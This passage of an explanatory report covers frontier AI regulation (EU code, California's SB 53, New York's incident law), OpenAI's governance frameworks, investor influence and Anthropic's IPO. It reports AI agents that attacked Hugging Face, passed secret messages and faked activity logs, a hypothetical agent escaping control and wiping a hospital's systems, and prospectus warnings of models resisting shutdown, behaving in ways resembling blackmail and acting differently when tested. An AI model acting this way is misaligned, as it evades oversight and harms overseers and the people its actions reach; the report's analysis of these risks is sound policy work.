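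The code also calls for qualified outside evaluators to test a model. A company can skip this if the model is similarly safe to one that has already passed, or if the company looked for evaluators early and could not find suitable ones. The second exception is reasonable while there are so few evaluators, but it gives a company little reason to help create more.

A company can describe these arrangements loosely in public, as OpenAI does in its compliance document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. The document makes OpenAI Ireland Limited responsible for following the EU code and gives that subsidiary's board oversight of systemic risk "for EU purposes". The section on responsibility names companies and a board, but no executive. OpenAI calls the document a public summary, so the version for regulators may name people. The Dublin board may be able to keep a model off the European market,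 but the document doesn't say that it can stop researchers in San Francisco from training the model.

The Commission's powers are much greater than California's. For a company with €20 billion in turnover, the maximum fine would be €600 million. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), the Commission can also demand documents, get access to a model for testing and order a company to reduce risks. It can also ask a company to withdraw a model from the market. But the Commission says it prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues", and that this did not change in August. These private conversations may be the best way to get candid answers from engineers, but outsiders learn nothing from them.

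### One incident, three clocks

Suppose the hospital model is on sale in New York and the EU. At 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027, its developer learns that an agent running on the model has escaped its user's control and permanently wiped the systems of a hospital in Dublin. Patients are injured because their treatment is interrupted.

The staff on duty would first try to stop the agent and save its logs. Then the reports fall due:

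| Deadline | Who must hear | What staff must have ready |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tuesday 2 March, 9 a.m. | Police or another suitable authority, if anyone is still in imminent danger (California and New York) | What the agent is doing and who is at risk |
| Wednesday 3 March | The EU's AI Office | A first account of the harm and the model's part in it |
| Thursday 4 March, 9 a.m. | New York's new office | The date, why the incident qualifies, a plain description, and whether it involved internal use |
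| Tuesday 16 March | California's Office of Emergency Services | The same four facts |
| Every four weeks until the incident is resolved | The AI Office | Progress since the last report |
| 60 days after it is resolved | The AI Office | A final report, including the root cause and corrective action |

The two-day deadline applies to serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The code allows five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, property or fundamental rights. Future of Life Institute (2025) adds that signatories must look for incidents in outside sources such as press reports, and give users a clear way to report them.

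These deadlines affect how a company organizes its staff. OpenAI's document describes detecting an incident, investigating and fixing it, and then gathering information from that work for the authorities. With two or three days to report, the lawyers have to start while the engineers are still working out what happened. Somebody also needs the authority to send a report that may contain mistakes, even on a weekend. Both states let a developer amend its report later.

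The periods for reporting an incident start at different times. California's starts when the developer discovers the incident, and the EU's when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved. New York's can start earlier, once the developer has learned facts "sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has happened. OpenAI took a week to realize that its own models had attacked Hugging Face. In New York, a company that had the evidence in its logs but did not understand it could miss the deadline, although it could argue that it had not "learned" facts that nobody had read.

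Now suppose that an amateur had directed the whole attack, with the model only giving advice. This is the danger the developer's tests originally found, and neither state might require a report. Both laws define a critical safety incident as one of four things:

- someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk comes true
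- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe

Nobody stole the weights, lost control of the model or was deceived by it. A catastrophe must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. A cyberattack counts only if the model also acted without meaningful human oversight. The EU would still expect a report, because its test depends on the harm and the model's involvement.

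Oddly, the first of the four definitions also means that if a foreign government copied the weights of the hospital model, the developer would not have to report the theft to either state until somebody was hurt.

### Why California did not get a report on Hugging Face

The gap in SB 53 became obvious within months. At a hearing on 10 August 2026, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the attack on Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Nobody had died, and the known damage was far below $1 billion.

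The fourth definition is harder to dismiss. According to Mission Local, the agents left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs, which sounds like deceiving the developer. The law makes an exception for tests "designed to elicit this behavior", but OpenAI was testing the agents' ability to hack, not their willingness to deceive OpenAI, so the state could reasonably have argued that the exception did not apply. The state would still have had to show a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and OpenAI's own description of the attack as a "warning shot" would have helped.

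California sued OpenAI on 16 November under laws other than SB 53. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports claims of public nuisance and of unfair or fraudulent business practices, and does not mention SB 53. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, had subpoenaed the company at the end of September, and his office says OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions about similar incidents. General laws like these let the state act on harm that SB 53 does not cover, but they apply after the event and set no deadline for staff to contact the authorities.

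SB 1047, which California's governor vetoed in 2024, would have required yearly outside audits and a way to shut a model down. Its sponsor, Scott Wiener, believes it would have covered the attack. OpenAI opposed the bill but now wants SB 53 extended. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes the company's proposal that developers be required to monitor models during training and testing for behaviour that could breach another company's security. OpenAI was not running its monitors on the tests that led to the attack, so such a rule would have required something the company had failed to do.

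### OpenAI's two frameworks

OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* on 28 May 2026 as the document that SB 53 and the EU code require. Its older *Preparedness Framework* stayed in place as a voluntary policy. Not For Private Gain calls the new one a "watered-down version" of the old. The table compares the critics' reading of the older framework with the text of the newer one.

| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
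| --- | --- | --- |
| Models covered | Includes models that only staff use | Mainly released models, and some internal risks |
| At the most dangerous level | Stop further development | Do not release unless safeguards make the risk acceptable |
| Outside experts | OpenAI works with them on tests of models and safeguards | OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input" from them |
| Safety Advisory Group | Responsible for judging thresholds and safeguards | Its recommendations inform the decision "as available and appropriate" |
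| Risks covered | Biology and chemistry, hacking, AI research | Hacking, weapons of mass destruction, manipulation, loss of control |
| Penalty under SB 53 for a breach | None | Up to $1 million |

The critics are right about their main point, that where the two documents differ on what OpenAI must do, the firmer promise is usually in the one SB 53 does not enforce. If OpenAI kept developing a Critical-level model without safeguards, it would break the older framework but might not break the newer one. The word "may" also seems too weak for the EU code, which expects outside evaluation unless an exception applies.

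The new document is broader in one respect, because it includes manipulation, such as covert campaigns to influence an election. But OpenAI calls its approach to that risk exploratory and relies more on monitoring after release than on tests beforehand.

OpenAI gave its reasons when it published the document, some months before Not For Private Gain made the charge in September. OpenAI (2026) says the Preparedness Framework remains "the foundation" of its approach and includes practices that go beyond the law, while the new document applies the relevant parts to specific legal duties. The two documents define catastrophic risk differently, and the Preparedness Framework does not depend on the amount of computing used for training.

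That is a sensible reason to have two documents, but it does not explain why the legal one promises less. The most likely explanation is that SB 53 penalizes a large developer for breaking its framework but lets the developer decide what the framework contains, so a careful lawyer will put in as little as the law allows. Anthropic also has separate documents for compliance and for its own decisions, which suggests that this incentive matters more than anything particular to OpenAI.

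OpenAI may have cut too much from its framework. SB 53 requires a framework to describe how the company manages catastrophic risk from internal use, "including" the risk of a model getting around oversight. OpenAI's document covers internal models only "in some cases", and only for that one risk. California could argue that this leaves out part of what the law requires. For example, the document might not apply if staff mistakenly used the hospital model to probe a real network.

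The law also covers voluntary promises to some extent. SB 53 bans a developer from making materially misleading statements anywhere about how it manages catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. If OpenAI told the public that it followed the Preparedness Framework while knowingly ignoring it, the attorney general could sue over the statement. The ban would not stop OpenAI from openly withdrawing its promise to follow the framework.

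SB 53 could remove the incentive to keep two documents by requiring the framework to include every rule a company uses to decide on training and release. Companies might respond by making fewer promises overall, so the law would also need to set minimum content for the framework, such as outside tests and a named person who can stop a training run.

### The federal bills

The United States has no comprehensive federal law on AI. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, OpenAI's blueprint of 2 June 2026 proposed basing one on state laws, including those of California, New York and Illinois. Members of Congress have since put forward three stronger proposals, none of which had become law by early December 2026. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares them. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system for testing models and let the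 government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Main sponsor | What sets it apart |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FRONTIER Act | Representative Lori Trahan | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff | Government approval before the release of an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act | A discussion draft with one Republican backer | Government evaluators inside companies, liability for models' unintended actions against outsiders, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |

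The MONITOR Act would change the decision about the hospital model the most. Today the developer can release it and publish the risk summary the same day. Under the bill, the launch team would have to persuade a regulator first, so the safety staff's evidence would matter even if the chief executive had already decided. Without experts who could read that evidence quickly, the regulator would delay good models as well as bad ones.

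Requiring approval before release would probably not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI was still testing the models involved. Evaluators inside the company, as in the SAFE AI Act, would have had a better chance. One of them might have heard in May that agents were communicating between sandboxes, or asked in early July why OpenAI was about to resume the tests. They would need access to incident channels as well as finished test results, and a government contact who would respond when they raised a concern.

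The draft's liability rule would also give companies a financial reason to contain models during testing. At present, a company in Hugging Face's position would have to bring its claim under older law. But most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not apply until 18 months after it passed, which would be the middle of 2028 even if Congress passed it in January 2027.

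## What do investors ask for, and what do they get?

Investors have made a frontier developer change its legal form, which no AI law has yet done. OpenAI gave up its cap on profits partly because SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, wanted the cap removed before it put in new money.

Investors have this influence because frontier models cost so much. Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus* reports that Anthropic has raised $141.1 billion since its founding. The company spent almost $9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025. At the end of June it had over $130 billion in cash and short-term investments, but it has promised its suppliers several times that amount.

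Investors in OpenAI and Anthropic face the usual start-up risk that the product will fail, and also the risk that a mission guardian will hold back a successful one. PitchBook (2026), a research firm, calculated that Anthropic would need revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030 to justify its valuation of $965 billion earlier in the year. Anthropic took in a little over $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to newmoney's *Οι 240.000 λέξεις της Anthropic που τρομάζουν τους επενδυτές*. Delaying the hospital model by a month would barely affect the growth needed to reach that revenue, but refusing to build anything stronger for two years would probably slow it.

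OpenAI told the early investors in its for-profit company that they could lose everything and would be wise to see their investment "in the spirit of a donation".

### The usual protections

Most investors who put in billions want a return, so they negotiate terms. The table lists what they usually ask for. Most of the examples come from *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026), a critical study of OpenAI and Anthropic by two Harvard legal scholars.

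| Protection | What it gives an investor | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Votes | A say over directors and large deals | OpenAI's investors can remove some directors but cannot choose their replacements |
| Board seat | A vote on the company's main decisions | Anthropic's preferred shareholders elected one director until the listing |
| Veto | The power to stop particular actions | Some decisions of Anthropic's board could require that director's support |
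| Information | Early warning of trouble | Microsoft won the right to send an observer to OpenAI's board after the crisis of 2023 |
| Conversion right | The choice of turning a loan into shares | Amazon holds notes that it can turn into Anthropic stock |
| Commercial contract | Income that does not depend on the share price | Anthropic has promised Amazon and Google minimum payments for computing |

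The investors' veto at Anthropic was stronger than it looks. Before the listing, the company's charter allowed an agreement with investors to require either the preferred shareholders' director or at least 61% of the board to approve certain matters. The Trust's four directors made up 57% of a full board, so they could have blocked such a measure but could not have passed it by themselves. The agreement is not public, so outsiders can't tell whether it covered anything to do with safety.

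### How money changed OpenAI

Microsoft had few of these protections in 2023. It owned 49% of OpenAI's operating company but had no board seat and learned of Sam Altman's dismissal only minutes in advance. Later investors protected themselves through the terms of their investments.

The $6.6 billion that investors put into OpenAI in 2024 would have become debt if the company had not restructured. This put pressure on OpenAI to restructure, even if investors had no vote on the matter. Shareholders may get nothing back if a company fails to grow, but lenders can demand repayment, and OpenAI was spending heavily on computing. A director who wanted to keep the old structure would have had to explain how the company would repay the investors.

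SoftBank's own condition for new funding was that an ordinary for-profit corporation replace the capped-profit company. Under a cap of 100 times the investment, for example, an investor who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion, and the nonprofit would get anything above that.

The attorneys general of California and Delaware later made OpenAI keep the nonprofit in control, but OpenAI still removed the caps on investors' returns, and the public lost its claim to the largest profits. According to Fried and Reiter, SoftBank's condition concerned the caps, which may be why the states could insist on nonprofit control without driving the investors away.

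Microsoft held 27% of the business after OpenAI's October 2025 restructuring, slightly more than the Foundation. Fried and Reiter read the charter as letting investors remove directors by a two-thirds vote that excludes the Foundation's shares. If votes matched ownership at closing, Microsoft had more than a third of the remaining votes, so the other investors could not have removed a director without its support.

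### Amazon and Google: large stakes, no votes

When Anthropic listed, Amazon owned 14.6% of the company and Google 13.4%, all in non-voting shares. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*, puts their combined investment at about $51 billion and their paper gain at roughly $260 billion.

Much of this gain comes from convertible notes, which are loans that the holder can turn into shares at a price fixed in advance. That price was about $2.09 or $5.05 a share, depending on the year, according to Infobae's *Amazon y Google controlarán juntos cerca del 30% del capital de Anthropic* (2026). At the offer price of $83, each dollar invested in the notes with the lower conversion price was worth about $40. If Amazon converted all its notes, it would own 23.6% of the company. A 12% limit prevents this for now, though it seems to apply to converting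 notes and not to owning shares, since Amazon already holds more than 12%.

Amazon and Google lost little by giving up votes, because the founders' special share would have outvoted them anyway. Not having votes may also help them with competition regulators. Lina Khan, who opened an inquiry into such investments when she chaired the Federal Trade Commission, told Axios that they create "the deep kind of conflicts" regulators had feared.

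The computing contracts may matter more than the shares. Whether or not it uses the computers, Anthropic has agreed to pay Google at least $121.3 billion between April 2026 and July 2033, and Amazon at least $110 billion between May 2026 and April 2036. Spread evenly, the payments would total about $27.5 billion a year while both contracts run.

If the Trust's directors persuaded the board to stop training stronger models for two years, Anthropic would still owe Amazon and Google about $55 billion for that period, and it has promised other suppliers much more. It could pay from its reserves for a while, but the pause would become harder to defend the longer it lasted, even if nobody at Amazon or Google asked Anthropic to resume training.

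The two companies also help to sell Claude. Customers who bought Claude through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services provided 11% of Anthropic's revenue in 2023 and about 44% between January and September 2026. The cloud companies keep a fee and can see some of Anthropic's prices, while selling competing models themselves. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that they may put their own computing needs, or those of competitors in which they have also invested, ahead of Anthropic's.

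Google and Amazon have strong reasons not to abuse their position as both investors in Anthropic and suppliers of its computing power. Their Anthropic shares were worth about $308 billion at the offer price, so withholding computing power to help Google's Gemini or Amazon's Nova models would be expensive for them. Anthropic also buys from several suppliers, though it could not replace a large one quickly.

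OpenAI's crisis in 2023 is the best evidence that a supplier can have influence without votes, because Microsoft helped reverse a decision it had no vote on. At Anthropic, the contracts probably have little effect on how carefully staff test one model, but they have much more effect on whether the company could afford a long pause.

### The Ben & Jerry's argument

Fried and Reiter think investors should worry about the mission guardians themselves, meaning people who choose their own successors, answer to nobody else and can override investors for the sake of a mission. The OpenAI Foundation's directors fit this description, as do Anthropic's trustees, though less completely.

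The definition leaves out some well-known companies under charitable control. The Hershey Trust, for example, appoints the chocolate maker's directors and uses its share of the profits to support a school. The foundation that controls the Danish drug company Novo Nordisk depends on the company's profits to fund its grants. Both want the business to make money, so they rarely have to choose between their purpose and the interests of other shareholders. OpenAI's Foundation may face that choice whenever a profitable model is dangerous.

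The argument then runs as follows:

1. No company can write a reliable bonus scheme for benefiting humanity, so guardians have no financial incentive to do the job well.
2. Investors cannot dismiss them for doing it badly.
3. Guardians may therefore pursue their own idea of the mission, or misjudge how much power they have.
4. If they provoke a strong enough reaction, they harm investors and also damage the mission. Fried and Reiter call this "double trouble".

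The main example is the dispute between Unilever and the independent directors of Ben & Jerry's. Unilever appointed Ben & Jerry's chief executive and controlled its finances, but nine of the 11 directors were independent and chose their own successors. For two decades the two sides kept their disputes private. The directors say they stopped Unilever from closing a factory in Vermont in 2008.

After the directors announced in July 2021 that they would not renew the Israeli licence, at least six US states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities. Unilever quickly lost almost $10 billion in market value, though it also published disappointing results that month. The directors' own cause suffered too, because the Israeli sales became permanent.

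OpenAI's board put the investors' whole stake at risk when it dismissed Altman, apparently in part over safety. After he returned, some of the researchers most concerned with safety left to start competing companies.

Anthropic seemed safer to Fried and Reiter because a clause let a large enough majority of its stockholders end the Trust's powers. They expected the clause to work mainly as a deterrent. Trustees who knew they could lose their positions would avoid extreme decisions, and investors would hesitate to use the clause when humanity was really in danger, because the public would blame them. Their expectation about investors seems optimistic, because investors would first have to agree that the danger was real, and they would have a large financial stake in the answer.

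Fried and Reiter's paper dates from May 2026, before Anthropic created the founders' special share. If Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, is right that the founders and employees can now overrule the Trust, outside investors have lost the protection that reassured Fried and Reiter. The founders own a lot of stock, but they have pledged to give most of it away, so they might tolerate losses that a pension fund would not.

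### How much can three cases prove?

Fried and Reiter found only three companies with guardians of this kind, and two of them had a crisis. Three companies are far too few to estimate how often the structure fails. Companies without guardians also have disastrous boardroom fights. A fair test would compare the two groups over the same number of years. The length of the comparison matters because Ben & Jerry's went two decades without an open conflict.

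Details of the cases also weaken the argument. Fried and Reiter themselves say the ice cream directors exceeded their mandate, which covered matters such as sustainable farming and was supposed to be nonpartisan. The directors' failure could be a reason to define a guardian's job more narrowly. OpenAI's safety committee has a narrower job than the 2023 board had, and its two known delays caused no public fight.

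OpenAI's investors faced a serious risk but did very well, with the company worth over $500 billion by early 2026. It is hard to say whether Altman's dismissal made OpenAI less safe, because nobody knows what he would have done if the board had never challenged him. Some careful people left, but the company later gained a safety committee that can stop a release.

The paper acknowledges several of these limits. It does not claim that guardians always fail, and its authors say they don't know whether society is better off with OpenAI's guardians. Fried discloses that he served as an expert witness in an arbitration connected with one of the disputes in the paper.

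Their practical point holds even with so few cases. An investor who buys into such a company takes a risk that is hard to price, and a guardian who acts without the support of staff and suppliers can lose badly. Fried told Gioino that someone might copy Anthropic's structure if it worked for 10 or 15 years. Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati did not adopt guardians at the start-ups they launched after leaving OpenAI.

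### The opposite worry

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, predicts that OpenAI and Anthropic will gradually put profit first despite their unusual structures. The term "amoral drift" comes from the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales.

In their original theory, the pressure comes from takeovers. Suppose a bidder offers a high price for a careful AI company and plans to raise its profits by releasing models with less testing. Each small shareholder knows that one vote will not decide the outcome, so even those who dislike the plan sell. The board anticipates this and cuts the testing itself to raise the share price and deter the bidder.

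OpenAI and Anthropic have largely prevented anyone from taking control of them by buying ordinary shares. But the chapter argues that this guards against the wrong people, because "superstakeholders" are more dangerous. These are employees, suppliers and others who hold a large stake in the company's future profits and are hard to replace. Even with few votes, an engineer with valuable stock can threaten to leave, and a cloud company can withhold computing power.

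Both arguments use the same five days in November 2023. Fried and Reiter argue that the board did too much. Microsoft and the staff easily reversed the board's decision, which the chapter takes as a sign that OpenAI may already have drifted far from its mission. Both can be right, because a board can do damage by making a decision it is too weak to enforce.

Most of what has happened since is consistent with drift from the mission. OpenAI removed its profit caps and much of the nonprofit's say over AGI, and competition led Anthropic to drop its commitment to pause. According to newmoney, Anthropic's prospectus lists mission drift as a risk, with competitive pressure, the loss of senior staff and rapid growth as possible causes. The prospectus presents drift as a threat to the culture behind the company's success, which is a business reason to care about the mission.

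Anthropic's refusal to accept the Pentagon's terms is the strongest evidence against drift, though it seems to have depended more on Dario Amodei's convictions than on the company's structure.

Anthropic's Class E shares favour employees who have pledged the most stock to charity, which could help with the problem of superstakeholders. But a valuable engineer who wants faster releases can still threaten to quit.

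Fried and Reiter do not expect another revolt at OpenAI soon either. The new directors presumably got their seats because they seemed less likely to start one, and engineers could take an abandoned project to a competitor. They warn about the directors' successors, whom nobody can predict. Drift seems the more likely failure at both companies over the next few years.

### Do investors charge for the mission?

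Investors who cannot change a company's structure can still pay less for its shares. In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* suggested that Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation might lead some investors to pay less, especially if its dispute with the Pentagon drew attention to that status again. But Axios expected most institutional investors to spread their money across the big AI companies, much as an index fund does. An investor that does this has little reason to bargain with any one company over its structure.

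Anthropic sold its shares at $83, above the range of $70 to $78 that Infobae had reported, so any discount for the mission was too small to prevent a successful sale. This seems inconsistent with the votes at Alphabet and Meta, where most outside investors wanted every share to have an equal vote. But investors may object to weak voting rights and still buy the stock when they expect it to rise. Proxy advisers, the firms that recommend how funds should vote, generally oppose unequal voting rights that never expire, but their advice can change little at Anthropic while the founders hold a majority of votes on general matters.

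OpenAI could face more resistance, because its charter bars directors from considering shareholders' financial interests on safety questions. Fried told Gioino that if this structure made it hard to list at a reasonable valuation, he would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to change the 2025 agreements. OpenAI cannot unilaterally end its agreement with California, and a disappointing share price would be a weak argument to make to officials whose job is to protect the charity.

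## What changes when a developer prepares to sell shares to the public?

A private company chooses which investors may read its accounts and contracts. To sell shares to the public, it has to publish them, accept legal liability for what it says, and keep reporting for as long as the shares trade. Anthropic did this in 2026 with the largest initial public offering (IPO) in history, and OpenAI has started preparing its own.

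### From a confidential draft to a share price

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) reviews the prospectus of any company that wants to list in the United States. Underwriters, the banks that run the sale, buy the shares from the company and resell them to investors.

| Step | What happens | Anthropic's dates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Confidential draft | The company sends the SEC a prospectus that the public can't read | 1 June 2026 |
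| Comments | SEC staff ask for corrections and missing information, and the company sends new drafts | June to October |
| Public prospectus | Anyone can read it, at least 15 days before the investor meetings | 26 October |
| Investor meetings (the roadshow) | Executives present the company, and investors say how many shares they want | From 10 November |
| Pricing | The company and the underwriters fix the price, and the SEC lets the sale go ahead | 18 November |
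| Trading | The shares change hands on an exchange | 19 November |
| Regular reports | The company reports every quarter and year, and promptly after major events | First annual report due in early 2027 |

Anthropic published its prospectus exactly 15 days before the roadshow, which gave outsiders only the minimum time to study it first. The SEC checks whether a company has told investors enough, not whether the shares are a good buy or the products are safe. Its staff could have asked Anthropic to describe the danger of the hospital model more clearly, but they could not have stopped the model's release.

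Anthropic sold 956 million new shares at $83 each, and its seven founders sold nearly 24 million of their own at the same price, for a total of $81.3 billion. The underwriters then bought another 147 million shares, which raised the total to $93.5 billion, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic falls below US$83 IPO price in swift reversal after record listing*. SpaceX set the previous record in June, when it raised $75 billion at $135 a share, or $85.7 billion including extra shares, The Tech Portal reports.

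Alongside the IPO, Anthropic arranged a private placement, a sale to chosen buyers, of $26 billion in non-voting Class N shares. Financer.com's *Anthropic IPO* lists seven buyers. Google and Nvidia took about $10 billion each, and AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and TSMC took the rest. All seven make chips or rent out computing power, so some of this money will probably go back to them. Altogether Anthropic raised about $118 billion for itself, before fees.

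Existing shareholders agreed to lock-ups, which limit when they may sell. Underwriters want these because many shares being sold at once would push the price down. Most holders must wait up to 180 days, and the founders and the largest holders up to 365, but the limits end in stages. Employees and directors other than the founders could sell up to 315 million shares on the first day. Further batches of 303 million to 353 million follow between 15 December and 2 February, and up to 1.7 billion more after the annual results.

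Dario and Daniela Amodei each sold about 3.4 million shares in the offering, for just over $280 million. Dividing the founders' total sales equally gives the same number, so the other five founders probably sold as much. Together the founders sold only about 1.4% of their stock, and the lock-up bars them from selling most of the rest until after the results for the third quarter of 2027. If Anthropic rushed out a dangerous model now and the harm appeared within months, the founders would still hold nearly all their shares when the price fell.

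### What executives may say before the sale

Securities law limits publicity before an IPO so that investors rely on the prospectus rather than interviews. If a chief executive promotes the shares too early, the SEC can delay the sale, and buyers may be able to demand their money back.

Anthropic announced its confidential draft registration statement in two short paragraphs. It said it had not decided the price or number of shares and that the notice was not an offer to sell. Rule 135, which it cited, lets a company announce a planned sale as long as the notice omits nearly everything that might attract a buyer.

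A chief executive can still discuss public policy. Dario Amodei published his September essay on slowing AI development while the SEC was reviewing Anthropic's draft filing. Hindustan Times' *Should Anthropic press pause on a potential $2trn IPO?* describes speculation that the essay would require Anthropic to amend the filing. John Coffee, a securities law expert at Columbia, said such amendments were common and quick.

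Policy is hard to separate from promotion at Anthropic. The State of AI points out that talking about existential risk had long helped the company by marking it out as the careful developer. An essay about danger could therefore attract some investors, even if it put off others.

The quiet period can also let a company avoid answering awkward questions. For its article *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026), the Los Angeles Times asked Anthropic about its purpose, its finances and the founders' control. Anthropic declined to comment, citing the publicity rules. Some of the answers were in the prospectus, but nobody could ask follow-up questions.

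### Liability, financial controls and the audit committee

People who buy shares in an IPO can sue if the prospectus contained an important false statement or was misleading because it left something out. They don't have to prove the company meant to deceive them. Directors and underwriters are liable too, unless they show they investigated with reasonable care.

If Anthropic's prospectus were found to have misdescribed its safety tests and the shares fell to $50 as a result, a buyer who had paid $83 could claim up to $33 a share. Claims would total about $37 billion if every buyer in the offering claimed the full amount. Many could not claim, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that buyers must trace their shares to the offering, which is difficult once employees' shares are trading on the same exchange.

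A warning protects the company because an investor who read about a danger can hardly claim to have been deceived about it. Coffee said that full disclosure would limit Anthropic's liability for securities fraud if disaster struck, but not its liability for a harmful product. The protection weakens if the company describes something that has already happened as only a possibility. In 2023 a federal appeals court in California let shareholders sue Facebook for presenting the misuse of users' data as a risk when it allegedly knew of a real case. By that reasoning, Anthropic could not safely write that a model "might" help amateurs attack hospitals if its own tests had shown that it did.

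A listed company also needs financial controls, the procedures that keep its accounts accurate. Managers must assess these controls every year, and at a company of Anthropic's size an outside auditor must also give an opinion on them. Newly listed companies have until their second annual report to do this, so Anthropic's first assessment is due in early 2028. An audit committee of independent directors hires the auditor and must have a way to receive anonymous complaints about accounting.

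None of this requires anyone to audit a safety test. But a listed company also needs disclosure controls, which are meant to get important information to the executives who decide what to tell investors. In 2021 the SEC fined First American, an insurance company, about $490,000 because its security staff had known of a serious flaw for months and the executives who made public statements about it had not. OpenAI's staff likewise noticed agents communicating between sandboxes two months before the attack on Hugging Face. At a listed company, failing to pass on that kind of information could break securities law, although a fine of $490,000 would matter little to OpenAI.

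### What Anthropic told investors about its models

Anthropic gave about 80 of the 261 main pages of its draft (31%) to risks and 48 to its business. SpaceX gave about 38 of 277 pages (14%) to risks, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. The version Anthropic published had 93 pages of risks out of 335. Page counts are poor evidence of candour, because lawyers add risks to protect the company. Jay Ritter, who studies IPOs, told CBS News that companies commonly list a great many risks.

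Anthropic says its models could resist shutdown, hide or manipulate information, and behave in ways "resembling blackmail" to keep themselves running. It also says that no single insurer, and perhaps not the whole insurance industry, could cover the harm from a catastrophe.

The most important passages for a release decision concern testing. A model may notice that researchers are testing it, which Anthropic calls "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". Such a model could behave better in the test than with customers. Some abilities may also be discovered only after release, and Anthropic might then have to withdraw or retrain the model, according to The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*.

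According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, Anthropic admits that deciding whether a model is safe enough to release takes judgment, and that it can't guarantee the right answer. Its models now help with its research, so AI might also progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models", a phrase quoted in Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Good test results for the hospital model would therefore be reassuring but wouldn't prove it was safe.

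Anthropic also warned investors that its mission could cost them money. It asked them not to see their investment in "purely transactional terms", according to The Irish Times, and said that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce revenue. As an example, it said it had recently delayed pretraining a new base model for more than a month to better protect its weights from theft.

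In the draft, Anthropic didn't disclose how much it spends on safety. It called the work "resource-intensive" and the returns unclear. Yet it had a figure for computing power, and said in September that safety work had used about 6% of the computing power for its AI research during a sample week in July. That figure would have been more useful than more warnings to an investor estimating the cost of the mission or a critic judging how seriously the company takes it.

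### Did investors and the public hear the same thing?

Anthropic was addressing both investors and the public that autumn. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, notes that the delay to the new model appeared first among the risks to investors and then, five weeks later, in Amodei's second essay on slowing down. The table compares the prospectus with Amodei's public statements, relying partly on thezvi's interpretation of the prospectus.

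| Subject | To investors | To the public |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New models | A "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases comes with being at the frontier | Anthropic will take as long as it needs to be confident in their safety |
| AI that helps to build better AI | Anthropic will lose to its competitors without it | The main reason to slow down |
| The delayed base model | A decision that could cost ground and revenue | An example of responsible pacing |
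| Slowing down alone | Apart from letting in outside evaluators, the whole industry has to act | Anthropic will not give in to business pressure |

The two accounts of the delay are compatible, since a safety measure can be both responsible and expensive. The statements about AI that builds better AI are much harder to reconcile. Amodei argues for a slowdown because he considers this process dangerous, but Anthropic's business depends on getting good at it. Both positions make sense if a law slows every developer equally. Without such a law, investors have good reason to expect Anthropic to keep pursuing it.

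The amounts of time also differ greatly. Moran reports that Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. The delay in the prospectus was a little over a month.

Thezvi accuses Anthropic of playing down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety. In this view, the company mentions existential risk only briefly, treats alignment mostly as an ordinary engineering problem, and tries to sound like a normal business. Hubinger, its head of alignment science, had publicly put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%. An investor could not tell from the phrase "catastrophic or existential risks" that a senior employee thinks the odds are that high.

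There is a reasonable case for Anthropic's wording. A risk section is meant to tell buyers what could damage their investment, and the company is liable for every sentence in it. Hubinger's figure is a personal estimate that no one could verify, so lawyers would hesitate to print it as the company's view. Few companies, if any, had ever told investors that their industry's product might end humanity. The State of AI adds that such a statement counts for more in a prospectus than in an essay, because management is legally liable for it and is addressing people who are deciding whether to buy.

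Liability explains the missing number better than the mild tone, because a company that wanted the most legal protection would describe the danger as bluntly as it could. Anthropic also had shares to sell. thezvi's charge seems right about cost in particular. Anthropic tells investors in the prospectus that the mission might reduce their returns, but gives little sense of how much money the founders would be prepared to lose.

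### The exchange rules Anthropic can ignore

Nasdaq normally requires that most of a company's directors be independent, and that independent directors choose the board's nominees and set executives' pay. As a controlled company, Anthropic is exempt from all three rules. Its audit committee members must still be independent, although a newly listed company has a year to comply fully.

The Standard reports only one use of the exemption, Daniela Amodei's seat on the nominating and governance committee. She is an executive, so she would not count as independent at any company.

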